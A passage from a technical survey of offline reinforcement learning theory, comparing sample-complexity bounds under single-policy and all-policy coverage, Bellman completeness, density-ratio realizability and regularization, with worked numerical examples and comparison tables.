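Liu and colleagues list the linear case as learnable and the general case as not, but don't explain the difference in that comparison. Elsewhere they observe that a set of plausible $Q^*$ functions generally doesn't determine the value of an arbitrary policy. This observation and Golowich and Moitra's closure result together explain why the linear case is easier.

In the four-function example, the learner needs to evaluate the policy that always ends with $z$. This policy has value 0 at states in $W_A$ and 1 at states in $W_B$, so its value function would show which group a state belongs to, but the class does not contain that function.

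Now take the average of the two last-step functions:

| Last action | Average at $s_A$ | Average at $s_B$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $-\tfrac12$ | $-1$ |
| $y$ | $-\tfrac12$ | $-1$ |
| $z$ | 0 | 1 |

The greedy action is $z$ at both states, and the backup is 0 on $W_A$ and 1 on $W_B$. This is the value function the learner was missing. A linear class that contains both last-step functions also contains their average, so Bellman completeness would require it to contain this backup. The known features of the middle states would then have to distinguish the two groups. With few such features, the learner could fit the value of ending with $z$ from a modest amount of data and check which first action leads to the valuable states.

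The four-function class contains no averages, so completeness imposes no such requirement. Using the four functions as features worked under all-policy realizability, but it doesn't help here because the backup of the average lies outside the resulting larger class, so that class isn't complete. Neither theorem covers the intermediate case of nonlinear classes that contain the averages of their members.

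## What can be learned from single-policy coverage without Bellman completeness?

A learner can find a near-optimal policy if its function classes contain a particular value function and a particular density ratio, and if the problem is regularized or has a clear best action in every state. The density ratio is the occupancy of a good policy divided by the data distribution. The learner has to estimate this whole function, whereas earlier bounds used only its largest value, the coverage coefficient.

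### Searching over occupancies

Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, start from the fact that finding an optimal policy is a linear program. Let $d(s,a)$ be a discounted occupancy, scaled so that it sums to one. Its average reward is linear in $d$, and a non-negative $d$ is the occupancy of some policy exactly when it satisfies a flow equation at every state $s$:

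$$\sum_a d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf 1[s=s_1]+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a').$$

Now attach a multiplier $v(s)$ to each equation, write $d=w\mu$, where $\mu$ is the data distribution, and subtract a penalty on large ratios. With a quadratic penalty the problem becomes

$$\max_{w\ge0}\ \min_v\ (1-\gamma)v(s_1)+\mathbb E_\mu\big[w(s,a)\,(r+\gamma v(s')-v(s))\big]-\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[w(s,a)^2\big].$$

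For $\alpha=0$, the optimal state-value function $V^*$ solves this problem for $v$, and the density ratio of an optimal policy solves it for $w$. In this sense, value functions and occupancies are dual. The learner can estimate both expectations from separate transitions. Because $v(s')$ enters linearly, one sampled next state is enough, and the variance term that biases estimates of squared Bellman error doesn't appear.

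The learner solves the sample version over a class of value functions and a class $\mathcal W$ of ratios. It then plays action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $\hat w(s,a)$ times the behaviour policy's probability of $a$. If it doesn't know the behaviour policy, it can learn the final policy by imitation from the weighted data, which requires only on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ more samples.

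"Realizability" here means that the function classes contain $v_\alpha$ and $w_\alpha$, the solution of the exact problem. This pair is a saddle point, meaning that no other $v$ lowers the objective at $w_\alpha$ and no other $w$ raises it at $v_\alpha$. It remains a saddle point when the classes are restricted, provided they still contain it. The assumption therefore concerns only this pair, whereas completeness imposes a condition on every function in a class and all-policy realizability imposes one for every policy.

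Still, realizability of the ratio can be a strong assumption. In the process used to prove the previous section's 2026 impossibility theorem, $\mathcal W$ would need one ratio for every possible split of the middle states, as in the hidden-subset problem. A sample bound containing $\log|\mathcal W|$ then grows with the number of states, so the positive result is consistent with the theorem.

### What regularization changes

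Zhan and colleagues give a two-step example in which the method fails without the penalty, even with infinite data. In state $A$, action $L$ leads to state $B$, which gives a reward of 1. Action $R$ leads to state $C$, where one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The data contain $L$, $R$ and $B$ but nothing from $C$, so the learner should choose $L$.

The optimal value is 1 at all three states. Suppose the value class contains only the optimal value function, and $\mathcal W$ contains one ratio whose policy chooses $L$ and one whose policy chooses $R$. Since $B$ and $C$ have the same value, both ratios give the same objective value. The learner may therefore choose $R$ and then have to guess which action to take at $C$.

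With $\alpha=0.1$ the value class has to contain a different function. Suppose $L$ and $R$ are equally common in the data, so the policy that plays $L$ has ratio 2 at $L$ and ratio 1 at $B$. At the solution, $r+v(s')-v(s)$ equals $\alpha w$ for pairs that the policy uses and is at most zero for the others:

$$1-v(B)=0.1,\qquad v(B)-v(A)=0.2,\qquad v(C)-v(A)\le0.$$

So $v(B)=0.9$, $v(A)=0.7$ and $v(C)\le0.7$. The value function now ranks $C$ below $B$, and the ratio that recommends $R$ gets a lower objective.

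The penalty also makes the objective curved in $w$, which the proof needs. Sampling error in the objective is of order $1/\sqrt n$. Because of the curvature, the mean squared distance between $\hat w$ and $w_\alpha$ is at most of order $1/(\alpha\sqrt n)$. The loss in return is proportional to the distance itself, which shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$. Let $C$ be the largest density ratio and measure $\varepsilon$ as a fraction of the largest possible return. Against the regularized optimal policy, the sufficient sample size is then of order

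$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^4}\Big(\frac{C^2}{\alpha^2}+C^4\Big)$$

up to logarithms. Competing with the true optimal policy requires a penalty of order $\varepsilon$ in total, so $\alpha$ must be of order $\varepsilon/C^2$, and the sample size grows to

$$\frac{C^6}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^6}.$$

For $C=4$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ this is about $4\times10^{15}$. The bound of Xie and colleagues, which assumes completeness for every policy in a class, gives 40,000 in the same units.

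The $1/\varepsilon^6$ bound requires the data to cover both the regularized and the true optimal policy. Zhan and colleagues remove the first requirement by searching only over density ratios up to a chosen limit, assuming the data came from running the behaviour policy. The learner then competes with the best policy whose ratio stays below that limit, even if the data don't cover an optimal policy. If the classes' approximation error and the optimization error total $e$, the guaranteed gap to the true optimum can't fall below order $e^{1/3}$, so an error of 0.001 may leave a gap on the order of 0.1.

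Without regularization, Zhan and colleagues obtain a $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate, but only under much stronger coverage assumptions. The data must cover the states that any policy can reach, and the optimal policy must visit every state with a frequency that is at least a fixed fraction of that state's frequency in the data. The second condition fails in the example because the optimal policy never visits $C$.

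### Two routes through the optimal action values

Other methods estimate $Q^*$ and use the density ratio only to test candidate functions. For any function $f$, the average of $r+\max_{a'}f(s',a')-f(s,a)$ over the data, weighted by the true density ratio $w$, equals the average Bellman error of $f$ along the optimal policy's path. The learner keeps each $f$ whose weighted average is close to zero for every ratio in $\mathcal W$.

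Chen and Jiang used this approach in a second paper, *Offline Reinforcement Learning under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability* (2022). As Liu and colleagues describe it, the learner picks the surviving function $\hat f$ with the lowest value at $s_1$ and acts greedily with respect to it. The guarantee requires a gap $\Delta$ between the values of the best and second-best actions.

A short calculation explains why, here for a finite horizon. Since $Q^*$ survives the test, $\hat f$ doesn't overrate the start state. Expanding $\hat f$ along the path of $\pi^*$ then gives

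$$\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{d_h^{\pi^*}}\Big[\max_a\hat f_h(s,a)-\hat f_h(s,\pi^*(s))\Big]\;\le\;b,$$

where $b$ is the total Bellman error of $\hat f$ on that path. Every step at which $\pi^*$ and the learned policy disagree adds at least the gap of $\hat f$ to the left side. The expected number of disagreements is therefore at most $b/\Delta$. Each costs at most $H$, so the loss is at most $Hb/\Delta$.

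Because $b$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, the required sample size scales as $1/(\Delta^2\varepsilon^2)$. A gap of 0.01 therefore requires 10,000 times as many samples as a gap of 1. The relevant gap is the gap of $\hat f$, which the learner can't control and which may be much smaller than the gap of $Q^*$.

The gap between the best and second-best actions often has no positive lower bound across states. If action values vary continuously over a continuous state space and the best action changes somewhere, two actions tie at the boundary. *Offline Minimax Soft-Q-learning Under Realizability and Partial Coverage* (Uehara, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) therefore allows small gaps if they are rare. If the optimal policy visits states with a positive gap below $t$ with probability at most proportional to $t^\beta$, the sample size grows like $\varepsilon^{-(2+4/\beta)}$, which is $\varepsilon^{-6}$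 for $\beta=1$ and approaches $\varepsilon^{-2}$ as $\beta$ grows.

Their other method needs no gap. It penalizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the learned policy's action probabilities are from the behaviour policy $\pi_b$. The best policy for the penalized objective is

$$\pi_\alpha(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_b(a\mid s)\,e^{q_\alpha(s,a)/\alpha},$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the soft Q-function, the action-value function of the penalized problem. Take two equally common actions whose values differ by 0.02, with $\alpha=0.1$. The policy chooses them with probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45. An estimation error that swaps the two values changes each probability by only 0.1, whereas a greedy policy would switch completely.

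Uehara and colleagues estimate $q_\alpha$ with an error of order $n^{-1/4}$, so they need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples to compete with $\pi_\alpha$. To compete with the true optimal policy, they shrink $\alpha$ like $n^{-1/8}$. The smaller $\alpha$ makes the policy more sensitive to errors and raises the sample size to $1/\varepsilon^8$. Their function classes must contain $q_\alpha$ and a companion function built from the occupancy of $\pi_\alpha$ when it starts from the data distribution instead of $s_1$. Starting from the data distribution removes the requirement that a density ratio exist for the initial states. This matters when a hospital applies data from a clinical trial to patients unlike those in the trial.

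### Estimating well and still deciding badly

Liu and colleagues make explicit the structure common to both routes. Suppose the data narrow $Q^*$ to a set of plausible functions that contains the true one. The learner may lose reward because this set is large, or because no single policy is safe for every function in it.

Their example has one state, two actions $x$ and $y$, and two plausible functions:

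| Plausible function | Value of $x$ | Value of $y$ | Loss from choosing $x$ | Loss from choosing $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_x$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $f_y$ | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0 |

Value-centred pessimism, the rule in the gap method, first picks the function with the lowest optimal value, which is $f_y$ at 0.51. The learner therefore chooses $y$ and loses 1 if $f_x$ is true. Policy-centred pessimism compares the worst-case value of each action, which is 0.49 for $x$ and 0 for $y$. It chooses $x$ and never loses more than 0.02.

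In a second example, either $x$ is worth 1 and $y$ is worth 0, or the reverse, and a third action is worth 0.99 in both cases. Every policy that is greedy with respect to a plausible value function picks $x$ or $y$ and risks losing 1. The third action is never optimal, but choosing it loses only 0.01.

With several steps, policy-centred pessimism is harder to apply because knowing $Q^*$ doesn't determine the value of other policies. Liu and colleagues let the learner consider every process $M$ whose optimal action-value function is plausible. Let $J_M(\pi)$ be the value of $\pi$ in $M$, let $\pi_M$ be the optimal policy of $M$, and let $D_M(f)$ be the squared Bellman error of $f$ in $M$, totalled along the path of $\pi_M$ before squaring. The learner picks a distribution $\rho$ over policies that minimizes

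$$\max_M\Big\{J_M(\pi_M)-\mathbb E_{\pi\sim\rho}[J_M(\pi)]-\eta\max_f D_M(f)\Big\}$$

for a chosen $\eta>0$. The minimum is the decision complexity. Since the true process $M^*$ is among the candidates, its own term can't exceed this number. Moving the last part of that term to the other side gives

$$\text{expected loss}\;\le\;\text{decision complexity}+\eta\max_f D_{M^*}(f).$$

The second term, the estimation error, depends only on how well the data cover the true optimal policy. If the data cover another candidate's optimal policy poorly, plausible functions can disagree with that candidate along the policy's path. The candidate's $D_M$ is then large, so the learner has less need to guard against it.

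The impossibility theorem for Bellman completeness fits this description. Completeness makes the estimation error small, but the decision complexity stays large. Liu and colleagues give three conditions that control each term:

| Controls the decision complexity | Controls the estimation error |
|---|---|
| value gap | Bellman completeness |
| curved set of action features | density ratio in a known class |
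| regularization | low Bellman rank, with paired samples |

Any condition on the left works with any on the right. Earlier work had covered two of the nine combinations, pairing a density ratio with either a gap or regularization. For gaps, the new rule depends on the gap of $Q^*$ instead of the gap of $\hat f$, and the learner doesn't have to know the gap of $Q^*$.

The second condition on the left suits continuous actions. Suppose $Q^*$ is linear and the available action features form a circle. Moving a distance $x$ from the best feature lowers the value in proportion to $x^2$, so the best action is unique but there is no gap. Balancing the two terms gives a sample size of order $1/\varepsilon^4$ if the estimation error shrinks like $1/n$.

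Low Bellman rank means that the average Bellman error of $f$ under $\pi$ is an inner product of two $d$-dimensional vectors, one for $\pi$ and one for $f$. The data must come in pairs of independent transitions from the same randomly drawn policy, so that the product of their Bellman errors is an unbiased estimate of the squared average error under that policy. The policies' vectors must also cover the vector of $\pi^*$. Liu and colleagues prove that learning from polynomially many samples is impossible if either requirement is replaced by its standard form.

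If there is a gap and Bellman completeness holds, the bounds imply that about $CH^5\log(|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|/\delta)/(\Delta^2\varepsilon^2)$ trajectories' worth of transitions are enough, where $\mathcal G$ contains the Bellman backups of the functions in $\mathcal F$. (The printed lemma would give $H^4$, but its proof applies Jensen's inequality as if the occupancies summed to one, when they sum to $H$.) The impossibility theorem implies that some dependence on the gap is unavoidable.

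A gap helps only when the learner is compared with the optimal policy. In the process with two hidden groups, suppose the first action $u$ always gives 0.1 more reward on average than $v$. The gap is then constant and easy to detect, but the learner can no longer use it to tell which action leads to the safe final state. Although the data cover a policy that goes there, the learner still needs a number of samples that grows with the number of states to match it. The pessimistic methods for linear MDPs and for policy completeness compete with every covered policy, and losing that guarantee matters when the data cover only a decent policy.

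### The faster rate with regularization

For regularized problems, Liu and colleagues reduce the sample size from order $1/\varepsilon^4$ to $1/\varepsilon^2$ by measuring the loss in the regularized objective, which is flat near its maximum. Changing the probabilities of two actions from 0.5 each to 0.51 and 0.49 gives a KL divergence of about 0.0002. With $\alpha=0.1$, the regularized objective for a single decision falls by only about 0.00002, while the plain reward may fall by 0.01.

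The average Bellman error $b$ controls the divergence between the learned and the optimal policy. The loss in the regularized objective is proportional to that divergence, so it shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The loss in plain reward is proportional to the square root of the divergence, so Liu and colleagues' bound for it shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$. This bound still improves on that of Uehara and colleagues, because it has no polynomial dependence on the number of actions and allows the penalty to be defined relative to a policy other than the behaviour policy.

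The constants are large. For a KL penalty, the proof multiplies $b$ by

$$3\Big(1+\frac{4H}{\alpha}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{H^3}{\alpha}\Big),$$

which is about $1.9\times10^8$ for $H=20$ and $\alpha=0.1$. The sample size grows with the square of this number. Competing with the true optimal policy requires $\alpha$ of order $\varepsilon$. The multiplier then grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, so $b$ must be of order $\varepsilon^3$ and the sample size of order $1/\varepsilon^6$. That is the same power as in the linear-programming method.

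| Method | Must lie in the classes | Against the regularized optimum | Against the true optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | regularized values and density ratio | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ |
| Uehara and colleagues, soft Q-function | $q_\alpha$ and its companion | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | $\varepsilon^{-8}$ |
| Uehara and colleagues, value gap | $Q^*$ and its companion | does not apply | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
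| Liu and colleagues, KL penalty | $q_\alpha$ and density ratio | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ in the regularized objective | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ |

Regularization avoids the impossibility theorem by changing which value function must be realizable. In the hard process, the behaviour policy's value function would reveal the hidden groups. If the penalty keeps the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, the function class must contain a regularized value function that also reveals them. If the penalty instead uses a reference policy that sometimes takes the unlogged actions, the regularized optimal policy takes them too, and the data no longer cover that policy.

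The same analysis gives Conservative Q-Learning, a widely used practical algorithm, its first guarantee with general function classes. The version that Liu and colleagues study minimizes

$$\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[f(s)-f(s,a)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[(f(s,a)-\hat{\mathcal T}f(s,a))^2\big],$$

where $f(s)$ is a soft maximum over actions and $\hat{\mathcal T}f$ is the backup estimated by regression. The first term is large when $f$ rates other actions well above the logged ones, so minimizing it pushes down inflated values for rare actions. The second keeps $f$ close to its own backup. Ignoring logarithms and powers of $H$, the loss in the regularized objective is at most of order

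$$\frac1{\alpha^2}\Big(\frac\lambda n+\frac C\lambda\Big).$$

Choosing $\lambda=\sqrt{Cn}$ makes this $\sqrt{C/n}/\alpha^2$, which again gives the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate for fixed $\alpha$. But the theorem assumes Bellman completeness, so it doesn't show that Conservative Q-Learning works without completeness. It also assumes that the data distribution at each step generates the distribution at the next step, as happens when one behaviour policy generates whole episodes.

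### Every policy realizable, one policy covered

None of these results settles the natural case of linear all-policy realizability, single-policy coverage and complete trajectories. In August 2025, Che knew of no theoretical work on this case but suspected that it is solvable with the same multi-step returns that work under all-policy coverage. The trajectory bounds from October 2025 and November 2026 don't settle it either, because they assume all-policy coverage.

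The 2024 state-skipping proof by Tkachuk and colleagues uses all-policy coverage to justify its final step, which picks the highest surviving estimate. This requires that an estimate that agrees with the logged data also be accurate along the path of whichever policy it recommends. With single-policy coverage, a rule can survive because its errors are on actions missing from the data, and picking the highest estimate favours such errors.

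Zheng's 2026 proof uses the assumption in two places. If $W$ is the error bar of a state, the loss against a comparator $\pi$ satisfies

$$V_1^\pi(s_1)-V_1^{\hat\pi}(s_1)\;\le\;4\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{d_h^\pi}[W]+2\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{d_h^{\hat\pi}}[W].$$

The second sum follows the learned policy, which the data may not cover. The first sum follows $\pi$, but it can be large even when the data cover $\pi$, because $W$ is the error bar of the least-covered action in each state. A driving log without dangerous swerves could have a large $W$ in every state. The algorithm would then skip every state and learn only from the returns of the logged drivers.

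Zheng's argument fails if we subtract a separate error bar from each action's estimated value, as is done in linear MDPs. Suppose the two actions in a state have true values 4.8 and 3.3, and the highest value after subtraction is 2. Any mixture of the actions has a value of at least 3.3, so the resulting regression target need not be the value of any policy, and all-policy realizability no longer guarantees that it is linear.

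The 2024 approach is better suited to pessimism because, in states where the choice of action matters enough, the expected value of any bounded function of the next state is linear in the features, even if that function includes a penalty. One could try to combine skipping with the rule of Xie and colleagues, which picks the policy whose lowest surviving value estimate is highest. A proof would have to show that the test for skipping rules still works when the data cover only the comparator policy.

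## How do the bounds compare in coverage, feature dimension and horizon?

For linear function classes, every algorithm needs at least order $CdH^3/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories on some problem, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient. The best upper bounds exceed this by a factor of $H$ under Bellman completeness with all-policy coverage, and by $dH^4$ under all-policy realizability. These gaps are usually smaller than the difference between the single-policy and all-policy coverage coefficients.

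### Common units

Sample sizes here are numbers of trajectories, each reward is between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is in units of return. A bound on transitions per step needs no conversion, because $n$ trajectories supply $n$ transitions at each step. Zanette et al. and Golowich and Moitra count transitions over all steps together, so dividing their totals by $H$ gives the number of trajectories.

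Discounted bounds are less direct. They assume that the dynamics are the same at every step, while the finite-horizon bounds let them change. Yin, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation*, list the best rates for tables of states in both cases. Let $d_m$ be the smallest positive probability of any state-action pair in the data. Changing dynamics require order $H^3/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$ trajectories, and fixed dynamics require $H^2/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$. (The paper prints $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$ in the second rate, which can't be right, since even a single choice between two actions takes order $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples.)

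With fixed dynamics, $H^2$ trajectories contain $H^3$ transitions, which matches the $(1-\gamma)^{-3}$ of the discounted tabular bound. Changing dynamics require learning $H$ separate tables, which takes $H$ times as much data. Replacing $1/(1-\gamma)$ by $H$ therefore turns a discounted bound on transitions into a bound on trajectories for changing dynamics. This is a rule of thumb, but it gives the right power of $H$ in the tabular case and for fitted Q-iteration.

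Some theorems scale the largest possible return to 1. An error of $\varepsilon$ in our units is then $\varepsilon/H$ in theirs, so a $1/\varepsilon^2$ bound gains a factor of $H^2$ and a $1/\varepsilon^6$ bound gains $H^6$. Yin and colleagues point out that after this conversion, the bound for Zanette and colleagues' actor-critic method depends on the horizon in the same way as the bound for Jin and colleagues' penalty method.

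The coverage coefficients satisfy $m_\pi\le\kappa_\pi\le\min\{C_\pi,1/\lambda\}$, where $m_\pi$ is the mean-feature coefficient, $\kappa_\pi$ the relative condition number and $\lambda$ the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance. Replacing a coefficient with a larger one keeps a bound valid but can make it loose. For example, if the data cover all feature directions as evenly as possible, then $\lambda=1/d$ and the bound of Jin and colleagues is of order $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. Substituting $C=1/\lambda=d$ into their bound for a single covered policy gives $d^4H^4/\varepsilon^2$, which is $d$ times larger.

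### The main combinations

The variance-weighted bound in the table comes from *Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Xiong, Zhong and colleagues, 2022). Yin and colleagues had published the same rate earlier, but Xiong and colleagues found a gap in that proof, which treats the value estimate for the next step as independent of the data in the current regression, although both come from the same trajectories.

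In the table, $C$ refers to the comparator, $B$ bounds the length of the weight vectors, and $L$ is the logarithm of the size of the function and policy classes.

| Representation | Coverage | Data | Trajectories, without constants and logarithms | Efficient algorithm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of $S$ states | one policy | either | $CSH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | yes | Li and colleagues |
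| Linear MDP | one policy | either | $Cd^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | yes | Jin and colleagues |
| Linear MDP | one policy and every feature direction | trajectories | $Cd^2H^3/\varepsilon^2$, above a threshold | yes | Xiong and colleagues |
| Linear, complete for softmax policies | one policy | either | $m_\pi dH^4/\varepsilon^2$ | yes | Zanette and colleagues |
| Linear, Bellman complete | one policy | either | $m_\pi B^2d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | yes | Golowich and Moitra |
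| Linear, Bellman complete | every policy | either | $C_{\mathrm{all}}dH^4/\varepsilon^2$ | yes | fitted Q-iteration, after Jiang and Xie |
| Linear, all-policy realizable | every policy | trajectories | $C_{\mathrm{all}}H^7d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | yes | Zheng |
| Linear, all-policy realizable | every policy | transitions | no polynomial bound possible | no | Foster and colleagues |
| Linear, all-policy realizable | one policy | trajectories | open | open | |
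| General, complete for a set of policies | one policy | either | $CLH^4/\varepsilon^2$ | no | Xie and colleagues |
| General, Bellman complete | one policy | either | no polynomial bound possible | no | Liu and colleagues |
| General, regularized values and density ratio | true and regularized optimal policies | transitions | $C^6H^{12}/\varepsilon^6$ | depends on the classes | Zhan and colleagues |

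The actor-critic bound also applies to linear MDPs, because linear MDPs are Bellman complete for every policy. In this setting it is smaller than the penalty method's bound, but it requires a finite set of actions. Xiong and colleagues note that methods based on value iteration can handle infinitely many actions.

### An instance with every parameter equal to 10

Take $C=d=H=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$, which is a tenth of the largest possible return. Under all-policy realizability, the 2024 bound of Tkachuk and colleagues gives

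$$C_{\mathrm{all}}^4H^7d^4=10^{4+7+4}=10^{15}$$

trajectories. The 2025 analysis gives $C_{\mathrm{all}}^3H^7d^3=10^{13}$, and Zheng's 2026 bound gives $C_{\mathrm{all}}H^7d^2=10^{10}$. For a linear MDP with single-policy coverage, the penalty method needs $Cd^3H^4=10^8$. Fitted Q-iteration and the actor-critic method each need $10^6$, under their own conditions.

Zheng's second theorem, which uses feature coverage, can give a smaller bound than the main theorem. Its bound is $2\times10^8$ when $B=H\sqrt d\approx32$ and stays below $10^{10}$ until $B$ reaches about 315.

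The variance-weighted bound gives $Cd^2H^3=10^6$, but its theorem doesn't apply to such a small dataset. The algorithm first estimates the variance of the next state's value, with an error of order $dH^3/\sqrt{n\lambda}$ that must be below about 1. This requires $n$ to be at least order $d^2H^6/\lambda$, which is $10^9$ trajectories even with the best possible feature coverage, $\lambda=1/d$.

Xiong and colleagues also analyse the penalty method with equal weights and an error bar smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$. That version needs $Cd^2H^4=10^7$ trajectories and has a threshold of only $d^2H^2/\lambda=10^5$. In this instance, variance weighting requires fewer trajectories only when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.1.

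Such thresholds are common. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write that much of the earlier literature proved sharp guarantees only for enormous samples. Researchers have recently removed this restriction for several major tabular models.

These bounds are useful for comparing proofs, but not for estimating how much data an application would need. They omit constants, which can be very large, and they apply to the hardest problem that satisfies the conditions. Yin and colleagues observe that offline methods often perform far better in practice than such bounds suggest.

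Part of the reason is that many problems are less random than the worst case. If all transitions are deterministic, the value of the next state has no variance, and the leading term of the variance-weighted bound falls from $Cd^2H^3$ to $Cd^2H^2$, which is a factor of 10 when $H = 10$.

### The effect of the coverage coefficient

So far we have used the same value of $C$ for single-policy and all-policy coverage, which hides the main advantage of single-policy coverage. In the binary tree of depth 20, the policy that always takes the right action had a coefficient of 8.2, while $C_{\mathrm{all}}$ was at least 1,048,576 for any data distribution. The next table uses these two coefficients and keeps $d=H=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$.

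| Bound | Coefficient | Trajectories with $C=10$ | Trajectories with the tree's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zanette and colleagues | one policy | $10^6$ | $8.2\times10^5$ |
| Jin and colleagues | one policy | $10^8$ | $8.2\times10^7$ |
| Fitted Q-iteration | every policy | $10^6$ | $1.0\times10^{11}$ |
| Zheng | every policy | $10^{10}$ | $1.0\times10^{15}$ |
| Tkachuk and colleagues, 2025 | every policy | $10^{13}$ | $1.2\times10^{28}$ |
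| Tkachuk and colleagues, 2024 | every policy | $10^{15}$ | $1.2\times10^{35}$ |

Fitted Q-iteration needs a hundredth as much data as the penalty method when $C=10$, but about 1,300 times as much with the tree's coefficients.

The two coefficients differ by a factor of about 127,000. By comparison, going from $H^3$ to $H^7$ multiplies a bound by 10,000 when $H=10$, and going from $d$ to $d^4$ multiplies it by 1,000 when $d=10$. The tree's $C_{\mathrm{all}}$ is also calculated for the best possible data. For the log in that example, collected by a policy that is right 90% of the time, $C_{\mathrm{all}}$ was $10^{20}$, and the requirement for fitted Q-iteration becomes $10^{25}$.

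This calculation isolates the effect of $C$ and doesn't describe learning in the tree. With indicator features for the tree, $d$ would be about a million and every linear bound would be useless. The comparison is relevant when a few features represent the problem well but most of the logged data come from a small part of the states and actions that policies can reach.

### One lower bound for all the linear cases

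A tabular MDP with indicator features is a linear MDP and satisfies all the representation conditions for linear classes, so a tabular lower bound applies under each of them. Yin and colleagues give $CSH^3/\varepsilon^2$ as the tight rate for tabular MDPs under single-policy coverage. This agrees with the discounted rate of $SC_\pi/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ transitions from the earlier section on pessimism. With two actions per state, $d$ is proportional to $S$, so the lower bound is of order $CdH^3/\varepsilon^2$, which is $10^5$ for the instance above.

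A simple process shows where the factors come from. An episode starts in a waiting state. At each of the first $H/2$ steps, a waiting agent moves with probability $1/H$ to one of $S$ decision states, chosen uniformly. There, the common action leads with probability $\tfrac12$ to a state that gives reward 1 at every remaining step, and otherwise to a state that gives no reward. The rare action changes that probability to $\tfrac12+\delta$ or $\tfrac12-\delta$, with an unknown sign for each decision state and step. The behaviour policy picks the rare action with probability $1/C$.

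A wrong decision costs order $\delta H$, and the agent faces a decision in a constant fraction of episodes. A learner that has to guess the signs therefore loses order $\delta H$ on average. To make this loss $\varepsilon$, set $\delta$ to order $\varepsilon/H$. Finding one sign then takes about

$$\frac1{\delta^2}\approx\frac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

tries of the rare action. A trajectory includes the rare action at a given state and step with probability of order $1/(HSC)$, so the learner needs about

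$$HSC\cdot\frac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2}=\frac{CSH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

trajectories. Two factors of $H$ come from the amount at stake in each decision. The third comes from having separate unknowns at each step, and it disappears if the signs are the same at every step.

All policies reach the decision states equally often, so $C_{\mathrm{all}}$ is also of order $C$ here. The lower bound therefore holds even under all-policy coverage, and even though the data are complete trajectories from one behaviour policy, which is the more informative format. It requires $C$ to be at least about 2.

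### Powers of the coverage coefficient and of the error

The first power of $C$ is necessary, because if the behaviour policy takes an important action half as often, learning about it takes twice as many trajectories. The fourth power in the 2024 bound for optimization and the third power in the 2025 bound came from the proofs or the algorithm, since Zheng achieves the first power under the same coverage and realizability conditions.

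It is less clear whether the sixth power in the bound for Zhan and colleagues' density-ratio method can be avoided. A comparison with the linear bounds doesn't show that it can, because the method assumes neither Bellman completeness nor all-policy realizability.

The power $\varepsilon^{-2}$ is necessary too. Zheng proves this for all-policy realizability with a single decision between two actions, which the behaviour policy takes equally often. One action has mean reward $\tfrac12+4\varepsilon$ and the other $\tfrac12$, and the learner doesn't know which is which. For $\varepsilon\le\tfrac1{16}$, any learner that succeeds with probability at least $1-\delta$ in both cases (here $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure) needs at least

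$$\frac{\log(1/(4\delta))}{32\,(\log3)\,\varepsilon^2}$$

trajectories. For $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$ this is about 460. The theorem fixes $H=1$ and $d=C=2$, so it says nothing about the other powers. The process with decision states satisfies all-policy realizability as well and fills in the rest. It leaves Zheng's bound a factor of $dH^4$, or $10^5$ in the instance, above the lower bound.

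### Powers of the feature dimension

The bounds for fitted Q-iteration and the actor-critic method have one factor of $d$, which is necessary, while the bound for the penalty method for linear MDPs has $d^3$. Three lower bounds for linear MDPs help explain the difference. They compare the loss of any algorithm with a sum of error bars along the path of the optimal policy $\pi^*$.

| Result | Order of the loss on the hardest problems |
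|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, lower bound | $\sum_h\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\lVert\phi_h\rVert_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$ |
| Jin and colleagues, upper bound | $dH\sum_h\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\lVert\phi_h\rVert_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$ |
| Yin and colleagues, lower bound | $\sqrt d\sum_h\lVert\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\phi_h\rVert_{(\Lambda_h^\sigma)^{-1}}$ |
| Xiong and colleagues, lower bound | $\sqrt d\sum_h\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\lVert\phi_h\rVert_{(\Lambda_h^\sigma)^{-1}}$ |
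| Xiong and colleagues, upper bound | $\sqrt d\sum_h\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\lVert\phi_h\rVert_{(\Lambda_h^\sigma)^{-1}}$ |

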